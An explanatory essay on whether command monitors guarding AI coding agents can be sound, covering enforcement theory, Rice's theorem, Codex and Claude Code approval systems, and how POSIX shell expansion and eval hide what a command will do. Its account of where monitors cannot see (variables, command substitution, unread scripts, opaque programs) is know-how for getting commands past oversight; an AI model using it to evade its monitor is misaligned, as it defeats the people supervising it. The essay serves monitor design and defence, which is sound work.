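# Can action monitors stay sound when agents use dynamically evaluated languages?

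## What it means for a command monitor to be sound

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out what the model writes. Agents do much of their work on a computer through interpreters, which are programs that read and execute text in a language, commonly Unix shell, Python or JavaScript. A command monitor is a program that checks each command before it reaches the interpreter and allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. A single command can delete files or send private data to a stranger, sometimes irreversibly, so it matters how reliable the monitor's approval is. This is hard to establish in these languages because the text the monitor reads may be only part of the program that eventually runs.

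### From proposed text to running program

When a model uses a tool, it only proposes a call, and other software executes it, as Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) explain in *From model to agent*, their account of OpenAI's tools for building agents. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with either a final message or a request to run something. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file, and the model first requests the shell command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. Codex runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no further request, and one turn of conversation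 can contain hundreds of commands.

A monitor judges a command after the agent requests it and before it runs, usually with little information. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research monitor of the same name for shell commands. It receives the command text and a few facts about the machine: the locations of the project folder and the user's home directory, and enough file metadata to follow links. It does not receive the user's request, the conversation or the model's reasoning, and it judges each command separately. Codex has a simpler mechanism, in which users write rules for commands that are to run outside its sandbox (an enclosure in which the operating system restricts what a program can access). According to OpenAI's *Rules*, each rule gives one of three verdicts, "allow", "prompt" or "forbidden", and the strictest verdict applies when several rules match.

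### Soundness alone is cheap

A policy is the rule that separates permitted executions from forbidden ones. It concerns executions and not texts, since the same text can be fine on one machine and ruinous on another. A monitor is sound if every command it allows obeys the policy in every environment its stated assumptions cover. "Environment" means everything outside the command's text that can influence the run, such as files, variables, installed programs and the network. Write *E* for the set of environments the assumptions cover, *P* for the set of permitted executions, and runs(*c*, *e*) for the executions that command *c* can have in environment *e*. Soundness is then the condition

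> if the monitor allows *c*, then runs(*c*, *e*) ⊆ *P* for every *e* in *E*.

Nothing in this condition limits refusals. A monitor that refuses everything satisfies it for any policy whatever, because there is no allowed command that could go wrong. A monitor that allows everything never gets in anyone's way, and it is sound only if no command could break the policy in the first place. Meyer, in *Soundness and completeness*, makes the same observation about program checkers in general: rejecting every case gives soundness for free, and accepting every case gives completeness, the property of passing everything acceptable. Nobody would install either one. There are four possible outcomes for a command:

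| | Harmless (obeys the policy) | Harmful (breaks the policy) |
|---|---|---|
| **Allowed** | work proceeds | missed violation |
| **Refused or referred to a person** | false refusal | violation stopped |

A sound monitor keeps the "missed violation" cell empty. A useful one also makes few false refusals, which are harmless commands that it blocks or sends to a person. For most interesting policies, no monitor can do both perfectly for every program, a limit that Meyer traces to Rice's theorem.

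Users judge a refusal by what the command would have done on their machine today, while soundness covers every environment in *E*. Suppose the policy forbids writing outside the project folder and the agent proposes `touch "$LOG"`, which creates an empty file at whatever path the variable LOG holds. Even if that path is inside the folder today, a sound monitor that can't read the variable has to refuse, because the path is outside the folder in some other environment in *E*. The user sees this as a false refusal. Some false refusals would therefore disappear if the monitor had more information.

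A monitor fails closed if it refuses a command, or refers it to a person, whenever it cannot determine what the command will do. Codex can send approval requests to an automatic reviewer, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* specifies that the action does not run if the review crashes, times out or returns something unreadable. CARE fails closed in part, since it refuses a command it cannot parse if the text also shows strong signs of risk.

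Asking a person counts as failing closed, but it only passes the decision to that person. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recounts that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally asked for approval of every file write and every shell command, which is close to the monitor that refuses everything. People asked this often stop paying attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. A monitor can therefore be sound in its own approvals even though the combination of monitor and tired human is not.

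### Two opposite uses of the word

"Sound" can mislead people who move between fields because its meaning differs. In mathematical logic, where the term originated, a deductive system is sound if it proves only valid arguments. In *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, Xie, Naik and colleagues trace the term to compilers, where it means that translation preserves what the program does, and to bug detection, where they take it to mean the ability to detect all errors of a certain class.

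Smaragdakis, in *From Soundiness to Soundness*, reduces these uses to one formula. An analysis is sound if everything it claims is true, and complete if it claims everything that is true. The claim depends on the tool. A data race is a fault where two parts of a program access the same memory at once without coordination. A race detector claims that each race it reports is real, so a sound one raises no false alarms but may miss any number of races. A type checker claims that a program it accepts will have no type errors, so a sound one accepts no program with type errors but may reject many good programs.

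A command monitor is a verifier, like a type checker, because its "allow" means that the command obeys the policy. It is sound if every command it approves does obey the policy, so a sound monitor never approves a command that breaks it. If each withheld approval counts as a bug report, a sound monitor reports every violation, which is what completeness means for a bug finder. Smaragdakis summarizes this by saying that a sound verifier is a complete bug finder. A bug finder that is sound in its own sense guarantees only that every command it refuses breaks the policy.

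This matters when someone uses an existing tool as a monitor. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, presents SaSh, a system that examines shell scripts before they run and warns about destructive mistakes. Its designers wanted developers to take the warnings seriously. They point out that almost any script has a dangerous execution in some pathological environment, so a tool that warned of every possibility would flag nearly every part of any program. SaSh therefore assumes that commands succeed unless the script explicitly tests for failure, and it looks for faults that appear even under favourable conditions. That seems like the right choice for a bug finder. But the absence of a warning from SaSh is not an approval in the verifier's sense, because its designers never promised that a script without warnings is safe.

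Meyer would drop "false positive" and "false negative" from these discussions, since "positive" can mean "this is safe" or "this is dangerous" depending on the speaker. "False refusal" and "missed violation" avoid this ambiguity.

Not every monitor aims to be sound, and it is not obvious that every monitor should. Liu and colleagues estimate that out of 10,000 commands, 100 of them dangerous, CARE would miss about 24 of the dangerous ones and wrongly block about 90 harmless ones. They present it as a partial reduction in risk, to be used alongside sandboxing. Xie and colleagues argue that whether soundness is good or bad depends on how the harm from missed errors compares with the computation and users' time that soundness takes. They expect people to choose soundness mainly where a single miss could be catastrophic. An agent with a shell may be able to take both harmless actions, such as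 listing a folder, and catastrophic ones, such as wiping a production database.

### Code that does not exist yet

A monitor that judges commands before they run has to rely on static analysis, which works out what a program may do without running it. Static analyses are sound because they over-approximate, meaning that they describe every possible behaviour of the program and perhaps some impossible ones. If this description includes nothing forbidden, the program cannot do anything forbidden.

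This works as long as the program is there to analyse. Shell, Python and JavaScript all permit dynamic evaluation, turning text into code while the program runs. Here is a harmless line of shell:

```
eval "$PAGER notes.txt"
```

PAGER is a variable in which people conventionally store the name of the program they like to read text with. The shell first inserts the variable's value into the string, and then `eval` treats the resulting string as a new command. If PAGER holds `less`, a text viewer opens. If it holds `wc -l`, the shell prints the number of lines in the file. The Python equivalent is just as short:

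```
print(eval(formula))
```

When `formula` holds the text `2 + 3`, this prints 5. If the program read `formula` from a file a moment earlier, the line alone doesn't show what it will compute. An over-approximation of either line has to include everything the interpreter can do, because the text could be anything. If the policy forbids any of those things, a sound monitor that has no information about the value must refuse.

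Much more ordinary commands also cause trouble. For example, `make $TARGET` tells the build program `make` to produce whatever the variable TARGET names. This command leaves a monitor with three separate unknowns.

One thing a monitor has to work out is what the command text becomes. Before running a command, the shell performs word expansion, which replaces variables, patterns and embedded commands with their results. This produces the argument list, which is the program name and arguments that the shell passes to the operating system. A `make` command whose argument is a variable might become `make test`, `make docs`, or plain `make` if the variable is empty. Predicting the argument list often requires reasoning about the current state of the shell and the file system. Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues report this in *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization*, their work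 on speeding up shell scripts automatically.

Even if the monitor has the exact argument list `make test`, it must still account for what `make` does. `make` is an opaque command, an external program whose code the monitor does not analyse, and shell scripts leave much of their work to such programs. Lazarek and colleagues deal with this by giving SaSh short specifications of what each known command does to the file system, so the analysis is only as good as the specifications.

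The remaining unknown is the state of the machine. `make` follows instructions in a file in the current folder and skips any step whose result is already up to date, so the same arguments can have different effects in different folders, or on a second run in the same folder. Even `cd build` succeeds only if a folder called `build` exists, and whether it succeeds determines where the following commands run.

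Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, give much the same three difficulties as the reason why checking shell programs ahead of time has seemed intractable, though they argue that it is feasible with enough machinery. The difficulties can also compound one another. For example, TARGET may hold the output of an earlier opaque command, which read it from a file. They also need different remedies. Waiting until the shell has expanded a command settles its text but doesn't show what `make` will do. Watching `make` run does show this, but only after it has started to act.

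### Sound with respect to what?

Since soundness refers to *P* and *E*, a claim that a monitor is sound is incomplete until someone states both.

Whether a run obeyed a narrow policy such as "writes nothing outside this folder" is a matter of fact, which can be settled by listing the files it wrote to and checking where each one lies. Codex's default on a user's own machine resembles this policy. The agent may write only within its workspace and has no network access, and the operating system enforces both limits. The details of such a policy still need to be spelled out, but they can be. OpenAI, for example, counts temporary directories such as `/tmp` as part of the workspace and makes some folders inside it read-only. However, the policy covers little, since it allows a command to erase every file inside the folder.

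A policy such as "does no harm" does not define a fixed set *P*, so the condition for soundness cannot be applied to it. Claude Code's current default is closer to this kind of policy. It uses a classifier that reviews each action and aims to block those that are "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment". Deleting a folder can be harmless or disastrous, depending on whether the user asked for it and whether a copy exists. Anthropic gives the example of uploading code, which can be routine or a leak depending on where the code goes. Two sensible people could read a complete record of the same run and disagree about whether it was destructive. A developer can still measure how often such a monitor agrees with human labels, and Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment. The company also states that auto mode "does not eliminate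 risk". But nobody could prove such a monitor sound, however good it became, without first replacing the policy with a more precise one. Meyer holds that people must decide subjectively what counts as a violation, and that soundness has a definite meaning only after they have done so.

A monitor's soundness depends on its assumptions as much as on its policy, and readers overlook the assumptions more easily. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. Liu and colleagues assume that file permissions, authentication and the operating system kernel's isolation all hold, and they leave changes between the check and the run to other defences. These assumptions are reasonable, but it is possible to assume too much. A guarantee is easier to give when it covers fewer environments and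 language features, and if *E* is empty, even a monitor that allows everything is sound.

*In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto on program analysis, says that a practical analysis may assume that `eval` does nothing unless it can work out the text in advance. The manifesto introduces the word "soundy" for analyses that are sound for most of a language but deliberately unsound for a few known hard features. It also warns that a result described as "sound modulo eval" is useless for programs that make serious use of `eval`, and very few large JavaScript programs avoid it entirely. A command monitor does better to refuse any command that contains a feature it cannot analyse, provided it can reliably recognise the feature. Its approvals then stay trustworthy, though it will also refuse some safe commands.

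## What each kind of monitor can enforce in principle

A command monitor allows or refuses a command before it runs. Other software can watch a program while it runs and stop it just before it breaks the policy, or alter the program beforehand so that it cannot break the policy. Computer scientists have worked out what each approach can enforce, assuming unlimited time and perfect engineering. Their results imply that a sound command monitor must refuse some harmless commands, and that checks during execution avoid part of this problem.

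### Watching a run step by step

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) defined a class of mechanisms called execution monitors. An execution monitor observes the steps of a running program, the target, and terminates it if its next step would break the policy. Firewalls, operating system access checks, and tools that trace system calls and can block them all work this way. The monitor has a record of what the target has done and is about to do, but no information about later steps or about what the target would have done in other circumstances.

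One of Schneider's examples is a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to track whether the target has read a file. It terminates the target if the target tries to send a message after the first read, and it permits every other step.

This policy is a safety property, which means that any violation happens at a definite point in the run and can't be undone later. A finite opening stretch of the run, called a prefix, is therefore enough to prove the violation. Schneider shows that execution monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor observes a single run, so whether that run is acceptable can't depend on other runs. It also has to stop the target once the run so far is unacceptable, even if a later step would have fixed the problem, because the target might end before taking that step. And it can reject a run only after finitely many steps.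 "Writes nothing outside this folder" meets these conditions because the first write outside the folder proves a violation. "Eventually deletes its temporary files" does not, because the program may still delete them no matter how long it has run.

Some safety properties also can't be enforced by halting the target. One example is a policy that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A violation occurs at a definite moment, but the monitor can't prevent it by halting the target, because the clock keeps running. Halting would prevent the violation if the policy counted the target's execution steps instead of seconds.

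Leaks of private data are harder to enforce against because information flow is a relation between several possible runs. Suppose a program reads a password and prints "done". The output reveals nothing if the program prints "done" for every password, but if it does so only for passwords longer than eight characters, the output reveals that the password is that long. The record of what this one run read and printed is the same in both cases. Schneider therefore places information flow outside what execution monitors can enforce exactly. The soundness condition given earlier has the same limit, since it compares each run separately with the set *P* of permitted runs. A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter safety policy. For example, forbidding all messages after a file read stops the file's contents from leaking through messages, but it also blocks unrelated messages.

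*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to agents by treating each tool call as one step of a longer run. A gate that approves or blocks each irreversible call before it runs can enforce safety policies such as a daily cap on transfers to one recipient, or a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access. This result assumes that the gate gets correct answers to factual questions about each call, such as whether an email contains personal data. Schneider had a similar worry about the ban on messages, because a target may have many ways to send one, some of them obscure, and the monitor's definition of "send" has to cover them all.

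With a shell, enforcement depends mostly on this assumption. Whether `make test` counts as sending a message depends on what `make` does after it starts. A command monitor may therefore act as an execution monitor for the agent's whole session, but it still has to analyse each command statically.

### Static analysis, monitoring and rewriting

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares execution monitoring with static analysis, which accepts or rejects a program before it runs, and with program rewriting, which modifies the program before it runs. The paper models programs as Turing machines, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer with unlimited memory. User input, and anything else the program learns only as it runs, is on a separate tape that the enforcement mechanism cannot read in advance. In the paper's main examples,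 a program satisfies the policy only if it behaves acceptably on every possible input, much as a sound approval must hold in every environment in *E*.

| Mechanism | Policies it can enforce exactly | Within reach | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | recursively decidable ones | "halts within 100 steps" | "never writes to the boot sector" |
| Execution monitoring | co-recursively enumerable ones that rewriting can also enforce | "never writes to the boot sector" | "behaves as if the secret file did not exist" |
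| Program rewriting | those for which an algorithm can make every program comply without changing the behaviour of compliant ones | "behaves as if the secret file did not exist" | "halts on at least one input" |

A policy is recursively decidable if an algorithm can correctly determine, in finite time, whether any given program satisfies it. "Halts within 100 steps" is recursively decidable because a program can read at most 100 input symbols in that time, so an algorithm can run it on every such input. Hamlen and colleagues count these runs as static analysis because they always finish with an answer. No algorithm can decide "eventually halts" for every program, but a static analyser can still guarantee that every program it accepts will halt by accepting only those that halt within 100 steps. It then rejects programs that halt later. Similarly, a sound command monitor that refuses whatever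 it cannot analyse can reject safe commands.

A monitor can enforce some policies even when no algorithm can decide whether every program complies with them. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that holds the code for starting the computer. But a monitor can block such a write when the program is about to make it. The policy forbidding these writes is co-recursively enumerable, which means that some algorithm eventually rejects every program that violates it but runs forever on programs that comply. The algorithm checks the finite prefixes of every possible run until it finds one that violates the policy, so it never stops if there are none.

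Hamlen and colleagues show that the co-recursively enumerable policies are only an upper bound on what monitors can enforce, whereas earlier work had taken them to be exactly the enforceable ones. First, the monitor's own intervention may break the policy. A monitor that can only terminate programs can't enforce a rule against terminating. Second, the monitor may detect a violation too late to prevent it. In their example, a service lends a resource to a program and cannot take it back. When the program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. The policy requires such announcements to be true. A monitor can notice when a program uses the resource after giving it up, but by then two programs may be using it at once. To block the false announcement, the monitor would have to predict everything the program might do afterwards.

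Rewriting avoids some of these predictions. A rewriter *R* turns each program *M* into a new program *R*(*M*), under two conditions:

> *R*(*M*) always satisfies the policy, and if *M* already satisfies it, *R*(*M*) is equivalent to *M*.

The rewriter never has to determine whether *M* was harmful. Suppose administrators want to hide a file from untrusted programs, so that each program behaves exactly as it would if the file were absent. No monitor can enforce this, because it would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file. A rewriter can enforce it by removing the file from every directory listing the program requests. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it. How much a rewriter can enforce depends on what counts as "equivalent", which Hamlen and colleagues leave open.

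A program that only allows, refuses or refers commands before they run is a static analyser in this taxonomy, so it can enforce only the smallest of the three classes of policies (apart from the policy that no program satisfies, which an analyser enforces by rejecting everything). But static analysis doesn't slow the program down, and a refusal leaves nothing to clean up, whereas a monitor that halts a program halfway may have to undo part of what the program did.

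### Holding actions back

Schneider's monitors respond to a violation by halting the target. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can also suppress the target's actions and insert its own. It can hold back a series of actions while the target continues as though they had taken effect, then release them once the series proves acceptable, much as a database handles a transaction.

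For example, a policy might require any program that takes an action to eventually perform an audit. A monitor that can only halt the program can't reliably enforce this. If it allows the first action, the audit may never come, and if it halts the program, it may stop one that was about to comply. An edit automaton can withhold every action until the program performs the audit. If the audit never comes, none of the actions take effect.

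Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce a class they call infinite renewal properties, provided that doing nothing is acceptable and that an algorithm can check whether a finite run is acceptable. In this class, an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are. The class includes every safety property and some other policies, such as the audit rule.

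The method fails when an action needs a response from outside. A monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. Ray makes the same point about agents, using the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation comes, but a gate that must immediately allow or block an irreversible payment can't enforce the rule without interfering with compliant runs. For an agent at a shell, the edit automaton's extra power seems most useful for effects that stay on the machine, such as changes to files.

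### Why a sound monitor must refuse some harmless commands

The argument against a perfect command monitor has four premises.

1. The commands can express any program. Shell, Python and JavaScript are Turing-complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation if they have enough memory.
2. The policy concerns behaviour, and some programs obey it while others don't. "Writes nothing outside this folder" is such a policy. "The text does not contain the word `curl`" is not, since a monitor can check it exactly by reading the text, though the check reveals little about what the command will do.
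3. No algorithm can correctly sort all programs by such a policy.
4. The monitor is an algorithm, and it reaches a verdict on every command in finite time.

The monitor must therefore get some commands wrong, and if it is sound, all its mistakes are false refusals.

No algorithm can sort all programs by whether they would break a policy such as one against writing outside a given folder, a result usually known as Rice's theorem. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) deals with the sets of numbers that programs can generate. It proves that if some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no general method can decide from a program whether its set has the property. A short argument extends this to actions such as writing a file. Suppose a program performs some calculation and then writes outside the folder. The program breaks the policy exactly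 if the calculation finishes. A monitor that sorted every program correctly could therefore determine whether any given calculation will finish, but Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows how to construct a harmless program that a given sound checker will not approve. The program runs the checker on its own text. If the checker approves, the program performs the forbidden action, and otherwise it does nothing. A sound checker therefore can't approve the program, so the program never does anything forbidden. It is only slightly longer than the checker.

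A monitor's designer can give up one of the premises, but doing so has drawbacks. The introductory page *Abstract Interpretation* lists three ways for an automatic tool to cope with undecidability: it may run forever on some programs, miss some errors or raise false alarms. An agent can't wait forever, and a monitor that refuses after a time limit will again produce false refusals. In *Static Program Analysis*, Møller and Schwartzbach conclude that automated reasoning about software usually has to approximate.

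Several recent papers apply this result to AI agents, some more carefully than others. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no guardrail between an agent and a computer can block exactly the dangerous programs, if danger is defined by a non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. It also shows that no finite blacklist can block them all, because infinitely many programs behave in any given dangerous way. Both results are correct, but neither rules out a sound monitor. For example, a monitor that permits only a finite list of commands is sound if every command on the list is harmless in all the environments covered.

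*The Two Boundaries* (2026) claims that anyone who gives an agent a general-purpose programming language and then governs it by analysing its programs is "attempting to do what Rice proved impossible in 1953". That is true only if the aim is to classify every program correctly. A monitor can instead refuse any program it can't verify, and Rice himself noted that there will be "special methods for particular functions". The paper also denies that a runtime monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will break the policy. Predicting that action can be impossible, since the program might calculate forever before taking it, but an execution monitor can wait until the program attempts the action. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that a monitor which observes every action and can stop each one enforces a policy exactly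 whenever an algorithm can tell which finite sequences of actions are forbidden. A list of banned actions meets this condition.

### Short commands and finite machines

Agents mostly send short commands without loops, such as `mkdir docs` or `git status`, and a program without loops can't compute forever. If a monitor accepts only a restricted language of loop-free combinations of commands with fully specified effects, the first premise fails and Rice's theorem does not apply. An exact verdict may then be possible.

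A short command can start a program of any length. `python build.py` contains no loop, but the file it runs may contain thousands. Agents routinely write a script with one command and run it with the next, so together their short commands can express any computation. Short programs can also be hard to judge. Pérez-Acle's example, which is only a few lines long, checks the even numbers from 4 upward and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproved, is true.

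How the monitor fails on `python build.py` depends on what it can read. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish a mechanism that lacks information from one that has the information but can't compute the answer. If the monitor can't open `build.py`, and the environments in *E* include some where that file does damage, it must refuse the command to stay sound. The refusal is due to missing information rather than Rice's theorem, so more computation would not help. If the monitor does read the file, it must analyse an arbitrary Python program, and Rice's theorem applies. Dynamic evaluation can cause either problem, since the text that `eval` receives may come from outside or from a calculation the monitor cannot predict.

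Real computers have finite memory and agents' commands usually have time limits, so an algorithm could answer every question about them, but this doesn't help much. With a limit of *T* steps, a checker can run the program for *T* steps and see what happens. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. A checker that answers well before the limit is wrong about this program. In the worst case, a perfect check in advance takes about as long as running the command in a sandbox. A faster check has to leave some programs undecided or make mistakes.

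### How many refusals?

Rice's theorem shows that a sound monitor makes mistakes, but not how often. Amer and colleagues prove a stronger result for language models that can produce any text. If no algorithm can decide the policy, every sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. Otherwise, adding a finite list of exceptions to the guard would produce an algorithm that decides the policy.

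A monitor can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them rarely. Amer and colleagues stress that their results set no positive lower bound on the average error. Suppose an agent draws its commands from a fixed probability distribution. For any share, however small, some finite list of commands covers all but that share of what the agent sends. A monitor that stored the right verdict for every command on the list and refused everything else would be sound, and it would almost never refuse a command that is harmless in every environment. Nobody has such a list, and it would not help with commands that are harmless only in some environments. The argument shows only that undecidability alone does not force a high rate of refusal.

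A useful monitor also doesn't need to recognise every harmless command. Pérez-Acle proposes dividing harmless programs into obligatory ones, which the monitor must allow, and optional ones, which it may block. The monitor then needs a set that contains every obligatory program and no forbidden ones, and an algorithm that can always determine whether a program is in the set. For a coding agent, the obligatory commands might be those it needs to read files, edit the project and run its tests. Reading files looks manageable. Running tests is much harder because tests are arbitrary programs, and many coding tasks depend on them.

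Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". The result is weak evidence about agents, because their commands are nothing like random programs and often call large pieces of existing software. An agent that has read malicious instructions may also send commands that an attacker designed to be hard to judge. The rate of false refusals depends on which commands agents send and how much of their effect a monitor can determine, so it has to be measured.

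## How a shell turns text into commands

After parsing a command and before starting the program, the shell produces the command's argument list through word expansion. Most programming languages compute an expression's value by evaluating its parts, but the shell treats much of a command as strings and replaces special codes inside them.

The rules come from POSIX, a standard for Unix-like operating systems that most shells follow at least in part. POSIX defines the shell language in 98 pages of prose. *Executable Formal Semantics for the POSIX Shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2020) turns this prose into Smoosh, a formal semantics (a mathematical description of how programs in a language behave). Smoosh is executable, so people can use it as an ordinary shell and test it against others.

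### Four stages and seven components

*Word Expansion Supports POSIX Shell Interactivity* (Greenberg, 2018) describes the shell as a loop that reads a line, parses it, expands it and evaluates it. Parsing divides the line into words at the spaces the user typed. Expansion turns these words into fields, the strings that become the program name and its arguments. Expansion has seven components, which the POSIX standard groups into four stages.

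In the first stage, the shell works from left to right and replaces four kinds of code. Tilde expansion replaces `~` with the user's home folder, and `~root` with the home folder of the user named root. Parameter expansion replaces `$x` with the value of the variable x. Command substitution replaces `$(ls)` with the output of the command `ls`, which is a list of files. Arithmetic expansion replaces `$((2+3))` with 5.

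The order matters because replacing one code can change the meaning of the next. Greenberg gives this example:

```
echo ${x=5} $((x+=1)) ${x}
```

If x has no value yet, `${x=5}` sets it to 5 and inserts 5. Then `$((x+=1))` adds 1 to x and inserts 6, and `${x}` inserts the current value, 6. The command prints `5 6 6`. If x had held 10 beforehand, the command would have printed `10 11 11`.

The second stage is field splitting, in which the shell breaks the inserted text into separate fields. In Greenberg and Blatt's example, a folder contains the files `a`, `b` and `c`, and the variable `x` holds `a b`. With `ls $x`, the shell splits the value at the space, so `ls` receives two arguments and lists both files. With `ls "$x"`, the quotation marks prevent splitting, so `ls` receives the single argument `a b` and reports that no such file exists.

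Another variable, IFS, determines where the shell splits. By default, the shell splits at spaces, tabs and line breaks. If IFS holds the letter `e`, a variable that contains `file1` turns into two fields, `fil` and `1`. This example comes from *Mechanized Semantics for Word Expansion in the POSIX Shell* (Blatt, 2018), an undergraduate thesis that preceded Smoosh.

Pathname expansion, the third stage, replaces patterns with the names of matching files. In a folder with files called `appall`, `apparition` and `applejack`, `echo appa*` prints `appall apparition`. If nothing matches or the pattern is in quotation marks, the shell keeps the pattern as ordinary text, so `echo "a*"` prints `a*`. The last stage, quote removal, deletes the quotation marks that the user typed.

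| Component | Example | What the shell needs besides the text |
|---|---|---|
| Tilde expansion | `~`, `~root` | the variable HOME, or the system's list of users |
| Parameter expansion | `$x` | the variable's current value |
| Command substitution | `$(ls)` | another command's output |
| Arithmetic expansion | `$((x+1))` | the values of any variables in it |
| Field splitting | `$x` when x holds `a b` | the results of the first stage and the variable IFS |
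| Pathname expansion | `appa*` | the names of files on the disk |
| Quote removal | `"a b"` | nothing |

A monitor such as CARE receives the command text and the location of the home folder, so it can usually work out what a plain `~` stands for, but not what `$x` stands for.

These seven components are the minimum under the standard, whose current edition (Open Group, 2024) permits shells to add an expansion of their own before all the others. How the shell processes a word also depends on the word's position. In the assignment `y=$x`, the shell copies the value of x without splitting it or searching for matching files, whereas the same `$x` after `ls` goes through every stage.

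### Why parsing does not settle the argument list

A parser can find a command substitution in the text, but it can't determine what the substitution will produce. Under Smoosh's rules, the shell creates a pipe, a channel that carries data from one process to another, and starts a copy of itself that runs the embedded command and sends its output into the pipe. The original shell reads all the output, removes any line breaks at the end and waits for the copy to finish. It then inserts the output into the outer command, where field splitting and pathname expansion apply to it unless the substitution is in quotation marks.

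Expansion and evaluation therefore call each other. To evaluate a command, the shell expands its words, and expanding a word may require evaluating another command with words of its own. An example from the standard is `${x:-$(ls)}`, which inserts the value of x if x is non-empty. Otherwise, the shell runs `ls` and inserts its output, so whether `ls` runs depends on the value of x.

Any effects of the embedded command also happen before the outer command starts. To get the exact argument list, a monitor would have to run part of the command it is supposed to judge, or predict that part's output, which no algorithm can do for every program.

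The shell can expand a filename pattern without running another program, but the result depends on the files on the disk. The parser doesn't recognise `*` as a code the way it recognises `$`. Greenberg and Blatt explain that the shell searches the disk at run time, using the results of the earlier stages. An asterisk in a variable's value can therefore act as a pattern even when the command's text contains no asterisk.

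The search also determines the number of arguments. Blatt's example, `mv * ../dir/`, moves files to another folder. If the current folder has *n* files whose names don't begin with a full stop, the command expands to *n* + 2 fields. A monitor could run the same search, but files may appear or disappear before the shell repeats it.

The shell also expands the program name. Under the standard, the command name is the first field left after expansion. The shell then looks for a built-in command, a function or an executable file with that name, so the meaning of even a plain name like `ls` depends on the shell's state.

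Some parsing also has to wait until the program is running. According to the Open Group, a shell that reads a program must execute each complete command before it parses the next one. The order matters because a command can define an alias, an abbreviation that the shell replaces with other text while parsing later commands. The shell also can't parse some arithmetic expressions until it has inserted the values of their variables. Greenberg's example is `$((1 $op 2))`, which is a valid sum if the variable `op` holds `+` and an error if `op` is empty.

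Greenberg, Kallas and Vasilakis (2021), in *Unix Shell Programming*, are pessimistic about static analysis. They consider `grep $PWD -in ~/.*shrc`, which searches the user's shell configuration files for the name of the current folder. An analysis is unsound if it assumes that variables and files won't change before the command runs, and they argue that it is ineffective if it assumes the worst about everything that could change.

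This seems too pessimistic for a command monitor. Many commands, such as `mkdir docs`, contain no codes or patterns, so expansion leaves their words unchanged. In other cases the monitor doesn't need the exact arguments. If the policy restricts only writing, it can allow `ls $x` whatever x holds, provided that `ls` is the ordinary listing program. Assuming the worst is a problem mainly when the unknown text could name the program to run or the files it will change.

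A different language design could remove some of the uncertainty. Oil Shell's *Simple Word Evaluation in Unix Shell* documents an option that makes every variable, command or arithmetic substitution produce exactly one argument, even if the result is empty or contains spaces. A monitor would still not have the argument's value, but the number of arguments would be certain. Patterns can still produce any number of arguments. Greenberg argues that this flexibility is a large part of what makes the shell convenient, since one short command can act on many files.

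### How Smoosh is built

Smoosh is a small-step semantics, which breaks execution into many tiny steps and gives a rule for each. The rules for expansion have roughly the form

> σ, *es* → σ′, *es*′

where σ is the shell's state, including its variables, functions, options and current folder, and *es* is the partly expanded text together with the stage it has reached. The rule gives the new state and the new text after one step. The state can change because some expansions, such as `${x=5}`, assign values to variables.

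For `ls $x`, with x holding `a b`, the text goes through these forms:

```
as parsed                   ls   $x
after replacing codes       ls   [a b]
after field splitting       ls   a   b
after pathname expansion    ls   a   b
after quote removal         ls   a   b
```

The square brackets mark text that came from an expansion. Smoosh records whether each piece of text came directly from the user, from an expansion or from inside quotation marks, because field splitting applies only to unquoted text from an expansion. Any analysis that predicts argument lists needs to track this too, because `a b` can become one argument or two depending on where it came from.

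A second set of rules covers how the shell evaluates commands. Many are routine, such as the four for `!`, which turns success into failure and failure into success. The most complicated rules cover what POSIX calls a simple command, which consists of a program name and its arguments, along with any variable assignments and any redirections of input or output to files. The standard has a twelve-point outline to explain the assignments alone, and an eleven-point outline to explain how the shell finds the program.

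Smoosh's two core functions total 1,034 lines of code, and the whole project took about a year and a half of one person's work. Greenberg and Blatt wrote most of it in Lem, a language for describing semantics. Tools can translate Lem into OCaml, which runs as an ordinary program, and into Coq, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

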